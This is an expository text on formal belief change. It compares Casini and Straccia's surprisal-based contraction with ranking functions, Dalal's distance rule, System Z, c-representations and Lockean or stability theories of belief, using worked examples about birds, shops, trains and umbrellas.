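The number s(φ) is the surprisal of φ, in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, three heads in a row have 3 bits, and a one-in-a-thousand event has about 10. The surprisal s(w) of a single world w measures how surprising it would be if w were the actual world. The surprisal s(K) of a belief set K measures how much the person claims to know, since it rises as they leave open fewer or less probable worlds.

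*How Much Knowledge Is in a Knowledge Base?* (Straccia, 2020) introduces "knowledge measures" for belief sets, at first assuming that all worlds are equally likely. On that assumption, the person who believes that the shop is open and has bread has 2 bits of knowledge, because they have narrowed four worlds to one. If they keep only the belief that it has bread, they have 1 bit, and if they keep only "if open, then bread", they have about 0.42.

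### The Principle of Minimal Surprise

Under the Principle of Minimal Surprise, a person should prefer the less surprising option. This cannot be the whole rule, because a tautology has a surprisal of 0. Someone who gave up α by choosing the least surprising belief set that doesn't imply it would also give up every other belief except tautologies.

Casini and Straccia therefore apply the principle in second place. The person first keeps as much information as logic allows, which means that they consider only the candidates, and then chooses the candidate with the lowest surprisal. If several share the lowest value, the person treats them equally and keeps what they have in common. A candidate that adds the world w has probability P(K) + P(w), so the least surprising candidate adds the most probable counterexample:

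[K÷α] = [K] ∪ {w : α is false at w, and no other counterexample to α is more probable than w}.

Here [K] is the set of possible worlds of K, and the formula applies when K implies α. If the worlds in [K] have rank 0 and the rank of each world outside [K] rises with its surprisal, the ranking rule admits the same worlds as the formula.

In Casini and Straccia's main example, someone believes that a certain animal is a bird and flies, that penguins and ostriches are birds, and that no animal is both a penguin and an ostrich. The probabilities are invented.

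| World | Probability | Surprisal in bits | In [K]? |
|---|---|---|---|
| flying penguin | 0.10 | 3.32 | yes |
| flying ostrich | 0.10 | 3.32 | yes |
| other flying bird | 0.15 | 2.74 | yes |
| flightless penguin | 0.15 | 2.74 | no |
| flightless ostrich | 0.20 | 2.32 | no |
| other flightless bird | 0.20 | 2.32 | no |

All six have wings. The remaining 0.10 of the probability is on two worlds with flying penguins that are not birds, which are not used below. P(K) is 0.35, so s(K) is about 1.51 bits.

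Now the person gives up the belief that the animal flies. The candidate that adds the flightless penguin has probability 0.50 and a surprisal of 1 bit. The other two each have probability 0.55 and a surprisal of 0.86 bits. They tie for least surprising, so the person admits both the flightless ostrich and the other flightless bird. The result has probability 0.75, and the person has lost log₂(0.75/0.35), or about 1.10 bits. (Casini and Straccia number the candidates ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃ in table order. Their printed result begins with "ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂", but their next line confirms that this should be ψ₂ ∨ ψ₃.) In general, a person who admits a set M of worlds loses log₂(1 + P(M)/P(K)) bits.

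The person still believes that the animal is a bird with wings. They also believe that if it doesn't fly, it isn't a penguin, because on these figures penguins are a minority of flightless birds.

We can also measure the other operations in bits. Adding a sentence β that is compatible with K gains −log₂ P(β|K) bits, so someone who believes K and learns that the bird is a penguin gains log₂(0.35/0.10), or about 1.81 bits. Revision can gain or lose bits. If the person instead learns that the animal does not fly, they end up with the two worlds that have probability 0.20 each, which together carry 1.32 bits, slightly less than K did.

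Casini and Straccia prove that their operations are exactly the AGM contractions. Every distribution yields one, because some ranking always leads to the same choices. For the converse, they start from the order of worlds behind a given AGM contraction and look for probabilities that fall as ranks rise. If the highest rank is r, we can give each world the weight r + 1 − κ(w) and divide by the sum of the weights. The shop's ranks of 0, 1, 2 and 2 give the weights 3, 2, 1 and 1, and so the probabilities 3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 1/7. (The published proof divides by the sum of κ(w) + 1, which is 9 for the shop, so the probabilities would add up to 7/9. The theorem survives the correction.)

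This result is a weaker argument for using probability than it may seem. Only the order of the worlds affects what a person admits, so any function that falls as probability rises, such as 1/P, would give the same contractions. The logarithm affects only the amounts lost. Casini and Straccia also show that, for any K, some specially built distribution reproduces the results of a rule that Mukesh Dalal proposed in 1988, although Dalal was trying to change as few facts as possible and they are trying to avoid improbable ones. Under Dalal's rule, a person admits the counterexamples that differ from some world of [K] in the fewest basic sentences. In the bird example, they would admit flightless penguins along with the other flightless birds, since each differs from a flying bird only in flying. Surprise can also be defined in other ways. Haret (2021), in *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators*,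 proposes a revision rule that minimises surprise, but measures it by the distance between worlds, taking into account both the old beliefs and the new information.

### How much information the rule gives up

Casini and Straccia also say their operations keep the amount of information as close as possible to the original. The figures for the birds do not fit that description.

| Flightless worlds admitted | Probability of the result | Bits lost |
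|---|---|---|
| penguin | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| ostrich | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| other bird | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| ostrich and other bird | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| all three | 0.90 | 1.36 |

A person who wanted to lose as few bits as possible would admit the penguin, the one world that the rule excludes. The same conflict arises whenever the counterexamples differ in probability. The loss is s(K) − s(K÷α), and s(K) is fixed, so admitting the least surprising candidate always loses the most information.

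The opposite rule would choose the candidate with the highest surprisal. Straccia's 2020 paper suggested something similar, a revision operator that maximises the knowledge in the result. Casini and Straccia say they tried this and found it questionable, because the person would admit the flightless penguin, which has probability 0.15, before the other flightless birds, which have a combined probability of 0.40.

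They were right to reject it. Suppose someone gives up the belief that their keys are in the drawer. They would lose the fewest bits by admitting only the most far-fetched alternative, say that a magpie took the keys. But they would then believe that if the keys aren't in the drawer, a magpie has them. Admitting the most likely alternative is much more sensible, even though it loses more information. So the Principle of Minimal Surprise is a good reason for the rule, but minimal deviation is not, except in the weak sense that the person considers only candidates.

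The example is also odd because, before the change, the person believes that the animal flies, although this has a probability of only 0.45. By the framework's measure, they would be less surprised to learn that they were wrong (0.86 bits) than that they were right (1.15 bits). The two worlds they later admit are also more probable than any world in [K], so P alone would not put the worlds of [K] first.

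This makes sense if, for example, the person had evidence about this particular animal. Perhaps they thought they saw it in the air, then found out they had been watching a different one. Their belief that it flies was never based on general frequencies, but those frequencies are a reasonable guide once the sighting no longer counts.

### One likely world against many less likely ones

Casini and Straccia's rule compares worlds one at a time, while probability theory compares propositions by adding up the probabilities of their worlds. The two methods can give opposite answers, as a constructed example shows.

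Someone believes that the morning train is running. It runs on half of all mornings. A strike stops it on 10% of mornings, and five kinds of fault (in the signals, points, track, engine or brakes) stop it on 8% each. No two of these happen together. If the person gives up the belief that the train is running, they consider a strike possible, because it is the most probable of the six counterexamples, but still rule out every fault. If they learn that the train is not running, they conclude that there is a strike and no fault, even though a fault is the cause on 80% of the mornings when the train doesn't run.

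The strike has a surprisal of 3.32 bits and each of the five faults has 3.64, but "there is some fault" has only 1.32. This could not happen with ranks, because a proposition has the rank of its lowest-ranked world. If each fault ranks above the strike, "there is some fault" does too. Surprisal breaks the third condition on ranking functions, because a group of m worlds can be up to log₂ m bits less surprising than the least surprising world in it. Here the five faults are equally probable, so the difference is the maximum, 2.32 bits.

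Casini and Straccia in effect use both methods, comparing single worlds to decide which ones to admit and adding probabilities to calculate the loss. Their objection to the opposite rule also relied on adding, since the 0.40 they compared with the penguin's 0.15 was the total for two worlds.

The strike is the most likely single explanation, and a person asked to guess the cause might well name it. Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, grant that what people ordinarily call belief in English often matches their best guess. But a best guess can be very improbable, and few people would want to reason from it as if it were settled.

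Goodman and Salow make a related objection to Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly's theory, in which a person rules out a possibility when another is more than 1/t times as probable, for a fixed t between 0 and 1. With t = 1, the person keeps only the most probable possibilities, which is also the result of Casini and Straccia's revision when the new information contradicts K. A smaller t makes the person more cautious. With t = 0.2, they rule out a possibility only if another is more than five times as probable.

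Even this is not cautious enough. In Goodman and Salow's example, someone is about to draw a card from a deck that is 90% likely to be ordinary and 10% likely to be a trick deck of 52 aces of spades. If they distinguish possibilities by the deck and the card, the trick deck is a single possibility with probability 0.1, while the ordinary deck divides into 52 possibilities with probability about 0.017 each. The trick deck is nearly six times as probable as any of these, so the person believes that the deck is a trick deck, although this is only 10% likely. With more cards in the ordinary deck, the believed proposition can be as improbable as we like, whatever the value of t.

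### Adding a basic sentence can change the answer

The person with the cards would reach a different conclusion if they asked only whether the deck was ordinary, because they would then compare 0.9 with 0.1 and believe that it was. Casini and Straccia's rule is also sensitive to how the possibilities are divided, because adding a basic sentence to the language divides the worlds more finely.

We can add to the train example the sentence "the union announced a strike", which is true of half the strikes and false whenever there is no strike. The strike now divides into two worlds with probability 0.05 each, while each fault is still a single world with probability 0.08. Someone who gives up the belief that the train is running now considers the five faults possible and rules out the strike, although only the language for describing the railway has changed. If they then learn that the train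 is not running, they conclude that there is a fault.

In the 2024 preprint, Casini and Straccia extend a distribution to a larger vocabulary by dividing every world into equal parts. This preserves the order of the worlds, but it suits only new sentences that are unrelated to the existing ones, such as one about the result of a coin toss in another town. The journal version omits this construction.

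A very fine division of the possibilities can also remove almost all guidance. Goodman and Salow discuss someone about to flip a fair coin 100 times. Suppose this person believes there will be between 45 and 55 heads and then gives the belief up. If a world specifies only the number of heads, the person admits 44 and 56 heads as possibilities. If a world specifies the whole sequence of flips, all the sequences are equally probable, so the person admits every counterexample, including 100 heads in a row.

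Ranks do not have this problem. Suppose the person adds a basic sentence and keeps the same ranks for all the old sentences. Each world splits into two, and the lower of their ranks equals the old world's rank. The lowest-ranked counterexamples to α therefore come from the same old worlds as before, and each of those worlds supplies at least one. So when the person gives up α, they keep the same beliefs in the old vocabulary as they would have without the new sentence. This agrees with Huber's view that the underlying set of possibilities should not affect how firmly a person disbelieves a proposition.

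### Ranks as orders of magnitude

Ranks and probabilities fit together if ranks stand for orders of magnitude. Let ε be a small positive number, and suppose that the probability of each world is roughly a power of ε:

P(w) ≈ c · ε^κ(w),

where c is a constant that may vary from world to world. *Action Networks* (2013) states the relation in this form. *Fast Belief Update Using Order-of-Magnitude Probabilities* (2013) makes it exact by defining κ(A) as the lowest n for which P(A)/εⁿ does not shrink to 0 as ε does.

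Both laws of ranking theory then follow from the laws of probability. If a strike has probability ε and each of five faults has probability ε², the total is ε + 5ε². As ε shrinks, the second term becomes negligible, so the whole has rank 1, the lower of the two ranks. Conditional probability is a ratio, and dividing powers of ε subtracts their exponents, so conditional ranks are differences. In general, taking the minimum of ranks replaces adding probabilities, and adding ranks replaces multiplying probabilities. Wilson (2013), in *An Order of Magnitude Calculus*, finds that order-of-magnitude probabilities are equivalent to a slightly generalised form of Spohn's ranking functions.

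Comparing single worlds and adding up worlds now give the same result. With ε = 0.01, the strike has probability 0.01 and the five faults have a combined probability of 0.0005, so the strike is the most likely single cause and is also more likely than all the faults together. Splitting a world in two doesn't change the result either, because halving a probability changes the constant but not the exponent of ε.

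In the original train example, the probabilities 0.10 and 0.08 are of the same order of magnitude, so all six causes should have the same rank. A person who gives up the belief that the train is running then considers all six possible and has no opinion about which is the cause. This avoids the false conclusion about the strike, but the person also doesn't believe that there is a fault, which is 80% likely.

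The same caution applies to a fair lottery with many tickets. Anyone who believes whatever is highly probable will believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that some ticket will win. Huber shows that in a finite lottery nobody with a ranking function can believe all of this. For at least one ticket, the proposition that it wins must have rank 0, and if the person treats the tickets alike, this holds for every ticket.

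Real probabilities seldom involve an infinitely small ε. *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Darwiche and Goldszmidt, 2013) studies what happens when ε is an ordinary number and a probability p gets the rank k for which εᵏ⁺¹ < p ≤ εᵏ. If ε is very small, every moderate probability gets rank 0 and the person believes nothing. If ε is larger, the person has beliefs, but the ranks may no longer agree with the probabilities.

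Darwiche and Goldszmidt tested this on a probabilistic network for diagnosing why a car will not start. They compared six possible faults under eight combinations of evidence from the fuel gauge, the lights and whether the engine turned over. With ε = 0.2, ranks and probabilities put the faults in the same order every time, as long as ties among the ranks were broken suitably. With ε = 0.02, they disagreed on the leading fault in three of the eight cases. In all three, the gauge read empty and the most probable fault was an empty tank, but the ranks put the fuel pump first. The strength of belief differed more than the order. In four cases the ranks at ε = 0.02 implied a definite belief that the pump was broken, although the calculated probabilities, when converted to ranks, supported no definite belief either way.

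Rounding to the nearest rank therefore does not remove the conflict unless the probabilities themselves fall into well-separated tiers. With ε = 0.3, the boundary at 0.09 falls between the train strike's probability of 0.10 and each fault's probability of 0.08. The strike gets rank 1 and each fault gets rank 2, so the person again concludes that there is a strike and no fault.

### How far apart the tiers must be

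The Lockean thesis, as the philosopher Richard Foley named it, is that it is rational to believe whatever has a probability at or above some threshold. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) work out exactly when such beliefs contain all their logical consequences, assuming that the threshold is above ½. There must be a sentence ψ that has the lowest probability of any sentence reaching the threshold, and each world where ψ is true must be more probable than all the worlds where ψ is false put together. The person's beliefs are then exactly the consequences of ψ.

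To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that ψ is the strongest belief but that one of its worlds, w, is no more probable than all the excluded worlds together. Then "w is not the actual world" is at least as probable as ψ, so it also reaches the threshold and the person must believe it. But it does not follow from ψ, which contradicts the assumption that ψ is the strongest belief.

If ψ has n worlds, its probability must therefore be above n/(n+1). The bird lover's belief set has three possible worlds, so it would need a probability above 0.75, but its probability is 0.35.

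The same reasoning applies after a person learns that α is false. If each of the lowest-ranked counterexamples to α is more probable than all the higher-ranked ones combined, then everything the person comes to believe is more likely than not, given that α is false. For this to hold for every α, each world must be more probable than all higher-ranked worlds combined.

The probabilities 3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 1/7 for the shop just miss this standard. A person who learns that "the shop is open and there is bread" is false will conclude that the shop is open without bread, but the chance that it is open, given what they have learned, is exactly one half. The probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 put the worlds in the same order and meet the standard, and with them the chance that the shop is open is two thirds.

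Such a distribution exists for every ranking of finitely many worlds. For N worlds, we can pick an ε below 1/N and give each world w a probability proportional to ε^κ(w). The worlds ranked above w then have a combined probability of at most (N−1)·ε times that of w, which is less than w's own. So every AGM contraction comes from some distribution under which adding up the probabilities of worlds and comparing worlds one at a time lead to the same beliefs. But the frequencies of train faults and flightless birds rarely have this form, and the framework allows any distribution.

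### Belief rules that take account of sums

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb builds the condition into the definition of belief. His stability theory requires a person's beliefs to remain probable on any supposition compatible with them. Let X be the set of worlds that the beliefs leave open, and take ½ as the standard for "probable". The hardest supposition for a world w in X is that the actual world is either w or something outside X. On that supposition the beliefs have probability P(w)/(P(w) + P(not-X)), which is above ½ exactly when w is more probable than all the worlds outside X combined. Flaminio and colleagues found the same requirement. In the train example, someone who learns that the train is not running can meet it only by leaving all six causes open.

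Stability at one moment doesn't guarantee that beliefs will change as AGM requires. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains that Leitgeb satisfies AGM's requirements by using two thresholds, one for stability and another for how probable a proposition must be for the person to believe it. The second threshold has to shift when the person learns something. According to the paper, it is hard to see why that shift would be rational for someone who did not already accept the AGM postulates.

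Goodman and Salow think that stability is too strict a requirement. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. The chance that this takes exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, which is also the chance that it takes more than n. Since no number of flips is more likely than all the larger numbers combined, a stable believer can have at most one non-trivial belief about the number of flips, namely that there will be only one. But most people would believe that it won't take fifty flips.

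Goodman and Salow's own rule adds up probabilities directly. A person starts with a question, ranks the answers from most to least probable, and leaves answers open in that order until their total probability reaches a threshold. They rule out the rest. With a threshold of 0.99, they believe at the start that the coin will land heads within seven flips, which has a probability of about 0.992. What the person believes still depends on how they divide the possibilities. With a threshold of 0.75, someone who learns that the train is not running will have no opinion if they ask which of the six causes is responsible, but will believe it was a fault if they ask only whether it was a strike or a fault. Goodman and Salow accept this because they think people ascribe beliefs relative to a question that comes from the conversation.

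They also accept that the rule violates the AGM postulates. If the first flip lands tails, the person believes that heads will come within the next seven flips, and so no longer believes that it will come by the seventh flip overall. The person has given up a belief after learning something compatible with everything they believed. The postulates rule this out, because someone who does not believe ¬α has nothing to give up before adding α.

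Goodman and Salow think that their rule gives the right answer here, and the alternative, AGM, has an awkward consequence. Someone who follows AGM and believes that heads will come by the seventh flip must keep that belief through six tails in a row, and will then be sure that the seventh flip of a fair coin will land heads. They could avoid this only by starting with no opinion about whether seven flips would be enough.

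## Where the ranking comes from

The ranking rule gives a definite answer only if a person already has a ranking, and the AGM postulates do not supply one. A ranking could come from the vocabulary in which a person states their beliefs, from rules about what is normal, or from observed frequencies. In the shop example, rankings from these sources give different answers about what a person should still believe after giving up o.

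### Counting differences

In *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, Dalal (1988) wanted a method that relies only on the beliefs themselves. The smallest possible change to a world is to switch the truth value of one basic sentence. Starting from [K], Dalal adds every world one switch away, then every world two switches away, and so on, until one fits the new information. The rank of a world is the number of basic sentences on which it differs from the nearest world in [K].

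In the shop example, "open, bread" has rank 0, "open, no bread" and "closed, bread" have rank 1, and "closed, no bread" has rank 2. Someone who gives up o (the shop is open) admits "closed, bread" as possible, because it differs from "open, bread" in only one fact. They therefore keep b (there is bread). Someone who gives up "open and bread" admits both rank 1 worlds and still believes that the shop is open or there is bread.

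Dalal works through the matching revision, where a database contains "a and b" and the new information is that at least one of the two is false. With Dalal's method, the result is that exactly one is false. Four rival methods of the time kept only the new information here, and Dalal considered losing less an advantage.

Counting differences makes sense in diagnosis. Suppose that each basic sentence states that one part of a machine works, and that each of the n parts fails independently with the same small probability ε. A world with d failures is at distance d from "everything works" and has probability εᵈ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵈ. The distance is therefore the probability's order of magnitude in powers of ε, which a rank can represent. If either one broken part or three others together could explain a fault, Dalal's method reports only the single part.

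Bread and opening hours are related, unlike independent machine parts, and the result also depends on which sentences count as basic. Suppose the person describes the shop with o and m, where m is "the shop is open if and only if there is bread". These distinguish the same four worlds, and the person believes both. But "closed, no bread" now differs from [K] only on o, while "closed, bread" differs on both o and m. The ranks become 0, 1, 2, 1, and a person who gives up o keeps m and loses b.

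Abe and Bob had the same beliefs about the Liberal Party and Ms. Smith, but they treated different sentences as separate beliefs. If we count differences in the sentences that one of them treats as separate, we get that person's result. Once the basic sentences are fixed, Dalal's method gives exactly one ranking for each belief set, but that ranking depends heavily on which basic sentences we choose. Dalal considered treating some basic sentences differently, so that a person would give up certain beliefs more easily, and accepted that this would relax the principle of fairness, which forbids arbitrary choices between equally good results.

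### Rules about what is normal

People often know what normally happens without being able to rank every world. A default rule has the form "if A, then normally B" and allows for exceptions. A ranking satisfies the rule if κ(A ∧ B) < κ(A ∧ ¬B), which means that a person who supposes A believes B. A world verifies the rule if A and B are both true there, and breaks it if A is true and B is false.

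The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised System Z, a method for turning a set of default rules into a ranking. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996) describe it in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*.

1. Find every rule that some world verifies without breaking any rule in the set. These rules form layer 0.
2. Set them aside and do the same with the remaining rules to find layer 1, then layer 2, and so on. If rules remain but none of them qualifies, the set is inconsistent and no ranking satisfies it.
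3. Give rank 0 to each world that breaks no rule. Give every other world a rank one higher than the highest layer from which it breaks a rule.

In the shop example, the rules are "the shop is normally open" and "an open shop normally has bread". The world "open, bread" verifies both, so both rules belong to layer 0. Each of the other three worlds breaks one rule, so the ranks are 0, 1, 1, 1. Someone who gives up "open" admits both "closed" worlds and keeps only "if open, then bread". Someone who gives up "open and bread" admits all four worlds and has no beliefs left about the shop.

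That last result seems drastic. It arises whenever all the rules are in layer 0, because there are then only two ranks and a person who gives up a belief has to admit every counterexample to it. System Z makes finer distinctions when some rules describe exceptions to others. Goldszmidt and Pearl's example includes the rules that birds normally fly, that birds normally have wings, and that penguins normally do not fly. If a person knows that an animal is a bird, the first two rules are in layer 0. The penguin rule is in layer 1, because any world that verifies it contains a bird that doesn't fly. A flying penguin therefore has rank 2, while a flightless one has rank 1.

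Each consistent set of rules gives exactly one System Z ranking, which assigns every world the lowest rank that the rules permit. Goldszmidt and Pearl consider this reasonable caution, since a person treats every situation as a serious possibility unless the rules compel them not to. The ranking satisfies the rules because, for any rule in layer j, some world verifies it and breaks no rule in layer j or higher. That world has rank at most j, while every world that breaks the rule has rank at least j + 1.

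To see that no lower ranking will do, let κ be any ranking that satisfies the rules, and let w be a world that breaks a rule in layer j. We need to show that κ(w) is at least j + 1. Since κ satisfies the rule, some world v verifies it and has κ(v) < κ(w). If j is 0, this is enough. If j is higher, v must break some rule in layer j − 1 or above, because otherwise the rule would have qualified for an earlier layer. The same argument applied to v shows that κ(v) is at least j, so κ(w) is at least j + 1. The argument has to stop somewhere because each new world has a lower rank than the one before. ∎

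The method also avoids listing the worlds. Sorting n rules into layers takes on the order of n² consistency checks, and finding the rank of any sentence then takes about log n more.

Some rules are firmer than others. In Goldszmidt and Pearl's example, people state "if Fred is shot with a loaded gun, Fred is dead" with more conviction than "if Fred is alive now, Fred will be alive at the next moment", and their conviction about the second depends on whether the moments are seconds or years apart. An extended version, System Z⁺, gives each rule "if A, then B" a strength δ and requires κ(¬B|A) to be greater than δ. If "the shop is normally open" has strength 1 and the bread rule has strength 0, the shop ranks are 0, 1, 2, 2. These are the ranks of the person who would be more surprised to find the shop closed than sold out. Each choice of strengths again gives a single lowest ranking, but somebody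 has to choose the strengths.

### Adding up broken rules

System Z has a known weakness with exceptional cases. The person who knows that the animal is a bird believes by default that it flies, has wings and is not a penguin. Suppose they give up the belief that it is not a penguin. A flightless penguin with wings breaks one rule and a flightless penguin without wings breaks two, but both have rank 1 because all the broken rules are in layer 0. The person has to accept both as possible, so they no longer believe that the animal has wings, even though a penguin's inability to fly is no reason to doubt that it has them.

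The computer scientist Gabriele Kern-Isberner developed a kind of ranking, called a c-representation, that avoids this. Each rule has a penalty, and the rank of a world is the sum of the penalties for the rules it breaks. If the penalties are 1 for not flying, 1 for lacking wings and 2 for a penguin that flies, the winged flightless penguin has rank 1 and the wingless one rank 2, so the person admits only the winged one and keeps the belief in wings. *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation* contrasts this use of addition with the maximum in System Z. If ranks stand for orders of magnitude, adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities, as one would for independent exceptions.

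The penalties have to be large enough for the ranking to satisfy every rule. Komo and Beierle (2020), in *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds*, state the exact condition. Write ηᵢ for the penalty of rule i, Vᵢ for the lowest total of the other penalties at any world that verifies the rule, and Fᵢ for the lowest such total at any world that breaks it. Then

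ηᵢ > Vᵢ − Fᵢ.

For both shop rules, V and F are 0, so the penalties can be any positive whole numbers. If a closed shop has penalty x and an open shop without bread has penalty y, the ranks are 0, y, x, x. Setting x = 2 and y = 1 gives 0, 1, 2, 2. The smallest penalties, x = 1 and y = 1, give 0, 1, 1, 1, the same ranks as System Z.

The two "closed" worlds tie whatever the penalties are, because they break the same rule. A person who gives up o therefore always keeps "if open, then bread". What a person keeps after giving up "open and bread" depends on the penalties. If the penalty is 2 for breaking o and 1 for breaking "if open, then bread", the person keeps o. If both penalties are 1, they keep nothing. If the penalties are 1 and 2, they keep "if open, then bread".

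| Source of the ranking | Shop ranks | Strongest belief left after giving up o | Strongest belief left after giving up "open and bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of differing basic sentences | 0, 1, 1, 2 | b | open or bread |
| System Z | 0, 1, 1, 1 | if open, then bread | only logical truths |
| Penalties of 2 and 1 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | if open, then bread | o |

A person who counts differences keeps b after giving up o because they treat bread as independent of whether the shop is open. A person who relies on the default rules has no reason to expect bread in a closed shop, because neither rule applies there.

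*A Constraint Logic Programming Approach for Computing Ordinal Conditional Functions* (2011) treats the choice of penalties as a constraint problem in which every solution gives an acceptable ranking. Choosing the smallest penalties doesn't always give a single ranking. Komo and Beierle use four rules: birds normally fly, penguins normally don't, penguins that are birds normally don't, and penguins are normally birds. With penalties of 1 for the first rule and 2 for the last, the penalties for the second and third rules must add up to at least 2. The pairs 2 and 0, 1 and 1, and 0 and 2 all work, and lowering either penalty in any pair breaks the condition. A flying penguin that is not a bird then has rank 4, 3 or 2, respectively.

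The difference affects contraction. Someone who gives up "if it is a penguin, it is a bird" always has to allow for a flightless penguin that is not a bird, which has rank 2. With the pair 0 and 2, they also have to allow for a flying penguin that is not a bird.

One response is to accept only the conclusions that hold under every acceptable choice of penalties. This is safe but laborious. Komo and Beierle report that with n rules, a person may have to consider penalties as large as 2ⁿ⁻¹. Another response is to add a principle that selects the penalties. System Z* uses the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond the given rules. The resulting ranking is a c-representation.

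### Frequencies

A person who has records can base the ranking on them. Suppose someone has looked through the shop window on 100 mornings and found the shop open with bread on 80, open without bread on 10, closed with bread on 3, and closed without bread on 7. If they put the believed world first and order the others by frequency, the ranks are, in the order listed, 0, 1, 3 and 2. When they give up o, they admit "closed, no bread" and keep "open if and only if bread". So each of the three results that the postulates allow for giving up o follows from a ranking based on some source.

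Casini and Straccia derive the ranking from frequencies, and their rule admits the counterexample with the lowest surprisal. A given set of frequencies yields one order, with ties only where the figures are equal, but the person first has to decide which frequencies to use. In one of their examples, a person believes that Bob has no pet. In Bob's country 30% of people have no pet, 30% have only a cat, 25% have only a dog, and 15% have both. If the person gives up the belief, they admit the possibility that Bob has only a cat. Figures for Bob's village, or for people with large gardens, might put dogs first.

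When there are no records, the obvious choice is to treat every world as equally probable, which Casini and Straccia call the worst case. With n basic sentences, each world has probability 1/2ⁿ. Every candidate then has the same probability, P(K) + 1/2ⁿ, and the same surprisal, so the person admits every counterexample. The worlds of [K] have rank 0 and all the others have rank 1. The result is the full meet contraction, which usually gives up too much. For the shop, the ranks are 0, 1, 1, 1, as in System Z, where the tie came from the rules rather than from a lack of information.

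Casini and Straccia note that "principle of indifference" names two different ideas. In probability theory, it means that a person with no reason to favour any option should give them all the same probability. In belief change, it means that a person should treat equally whatever they hold in equal regard. Someone with no information who follows both ranks all worlds equally and must then admit all the tied counterexamples, which gives full meet contraction. Straccia's original measure of knowledge assumed equal probabilities throughout, so it could not reproduce the other AGM contractions.

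### The believer's ranking or the world's

These sources also differ over what a ranking is. In *Iterated contraction of propositions and conditionals under the principle of conditional preservation*, Kern-Isberner, Bock and colleagues (2017) take the ranking to be the person's state of mind and derive the beliefs from it. Casini and Straccia's frequencies are facts about the world.

Huber showed that a believer need not start with a ranking of worlds, because grades of disbelief in sentences are enough to produce one. In a finite language, each world has a sentence that describes it completely, so the grades determine the ranks. With infinitely many basic sentences, different rankings of worlds can fit the same grades, but exactly one gives every world the lowest rank the grades allow.

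The main argument for treating the ranking as the believer's own is that people with the same beliefs, such as Abe and Bob, can reasonably give up different things. A person can also have evidence that general frequencies leave out. Someone who saw the bread van arrive this morning should expect the shop to have bread even if it is closed, although it has seldom had bread on mornings when it was closed. And a person who has never seen the frequencies cannot use them to decide what to believe.

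On the other hand, if a ranking only has to reflect the believer's own judgment, almost any contraction can be justified. Every contraction that satisfies the postulates comes from some ranking, so someone who thinks that only a magpie could have taken their keys is following the rule if they rank the world where that happened lowest. To call this a mistake, we need a standard that doesn't depend on their judgment, such as frequencies. A fixed distribution also lets us compare people. Casini and Straccia use the same probabilities for every belief set so that they can compare how much information each contains.

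Goldszmidt and Pearl's treatment of rules lies between these positions. They separate general knowledge, such as "birds normally fly", from facts about the case at hand, such as "this animal is a penguin". Every acceptable ranking must satisfy the general rules, while facts about the case only determine which worlds the person should now compare. The person who states a rule chooses its strength, but can still base that choice on facts, as in the example of Fred's survival over seconds or years.

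The argument about Abe and Bob concerns which ranking guides a person, and the argument about the magpie concerns whether that ranking is any good, so the two are compatible. A person can act only on a ranking they have, but they can base it on frequencies, and others can criticise it for ignoring frequencies. Frequencies seldom determine a ranking without the believer's input, though. The person who saw the bread van could check the record for closed mornings when the van had come, but only because they had seen the van themselves.

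## When several counterexample worlds tie

When the person at the shop gives up o, the ranking rule admits both "closed" worlds, which tie at rank 2, so the person loses b and keeps "if open, then bread". The postulates also allow admitting only one of the two worlds, so the claim that the person should admit both needs a further argument. Logicians have proposed other ways to handle a tie.

### Admitting every tied world

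Casini and Straccia appeal to the Principle of Indifference. The person has no reason to prefer one tied world to another, and so admits them all.

A symmetry argument supports them. Suppose that a contraction rule uses only the ranking and the set of worlds where the abandoned belief is false. Now swap the two "closed" worlds. The ranking stays the same, because both have rank 2, and so does the set of worlds where the shop is closed. The rule must therefore give the same result after the swap, so it admits both worlds or neither. It has to admit at least one of them for the person to give up o, so it admits both. ∎

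The argument works for any number of tied worlds because we can swap them two at a time. A person who admits only some of them must be using something besides the ranking, such as the wording of their beliefs, a second standard or a coin toss.

But admitting every tied world is not the smallest change. *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting* (2013) shows this in possibility theory, which gives each world a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. A person who learns something lowers the excluded worlds to 0 and raises at least one remaining world to 1. We can measure the change by adding up how far each world's degree moves.

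Suppose the two "open" worlds have degrees 1 and 0.6, the two "closed" worlds each have degree 0.3, and the person learns that the shop is closed. Lowering both "open" worlds to 0 changes the degrees by a total of 1.6. Raising one "closed" world to 1 adds 0.7 to that total, and raising both adds 1.4. Two changes therefore tie for smallest, each raising only one "closed" world. The standard rule of possibility theory gives every world the higher of its degrees under the two changes, so it raises both "closed" worlds to 1.

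The same conflict appears when we count bits, because admitting two tied worlds always loses more of them than admitting one.

### Picking one of them

Picking a single tied world is harmless within one contraction, but a person's picks across different contractions may not fit together. Suppose someone believes that their umbrella is at home. The only other places it could be are the office (u), the bus (v) and the café (x), and all three would surprise them equally. Suppose that when they give up the belief that it is neither at the office nor on the bus, they pick u over v, and so think it may be at the office. But when they give up the belief that it is at home, they pick v from all three, and so think it may be on the bus.

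"It is at home" is equivalent to the conjunction of "it is neither at the office nor on the bus" and "it is not at the café". A person who gives up the conjunction by admitting v no longer believes "neither at the office nor on the bus". By conjunctive inclusion, every belief that survives this change must also survive giving up "neither at the office nor on the bus" alone. But "it is not at the office" survives only the first of these changes.

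The same picks also violate conjunctive overlap. The belief "it is not on the bus" survives giving up "neither at the office nor on the bus", because the person picks the office. It also survives giving up "it is not at the café", because the café is then the only place to admit. Conjunctive overlap therefore requires it to survive giving up the conjunction of the two, which amounts to "it is at home". But the person who gives up "it is at home" picks the bus, and so loses the belief.

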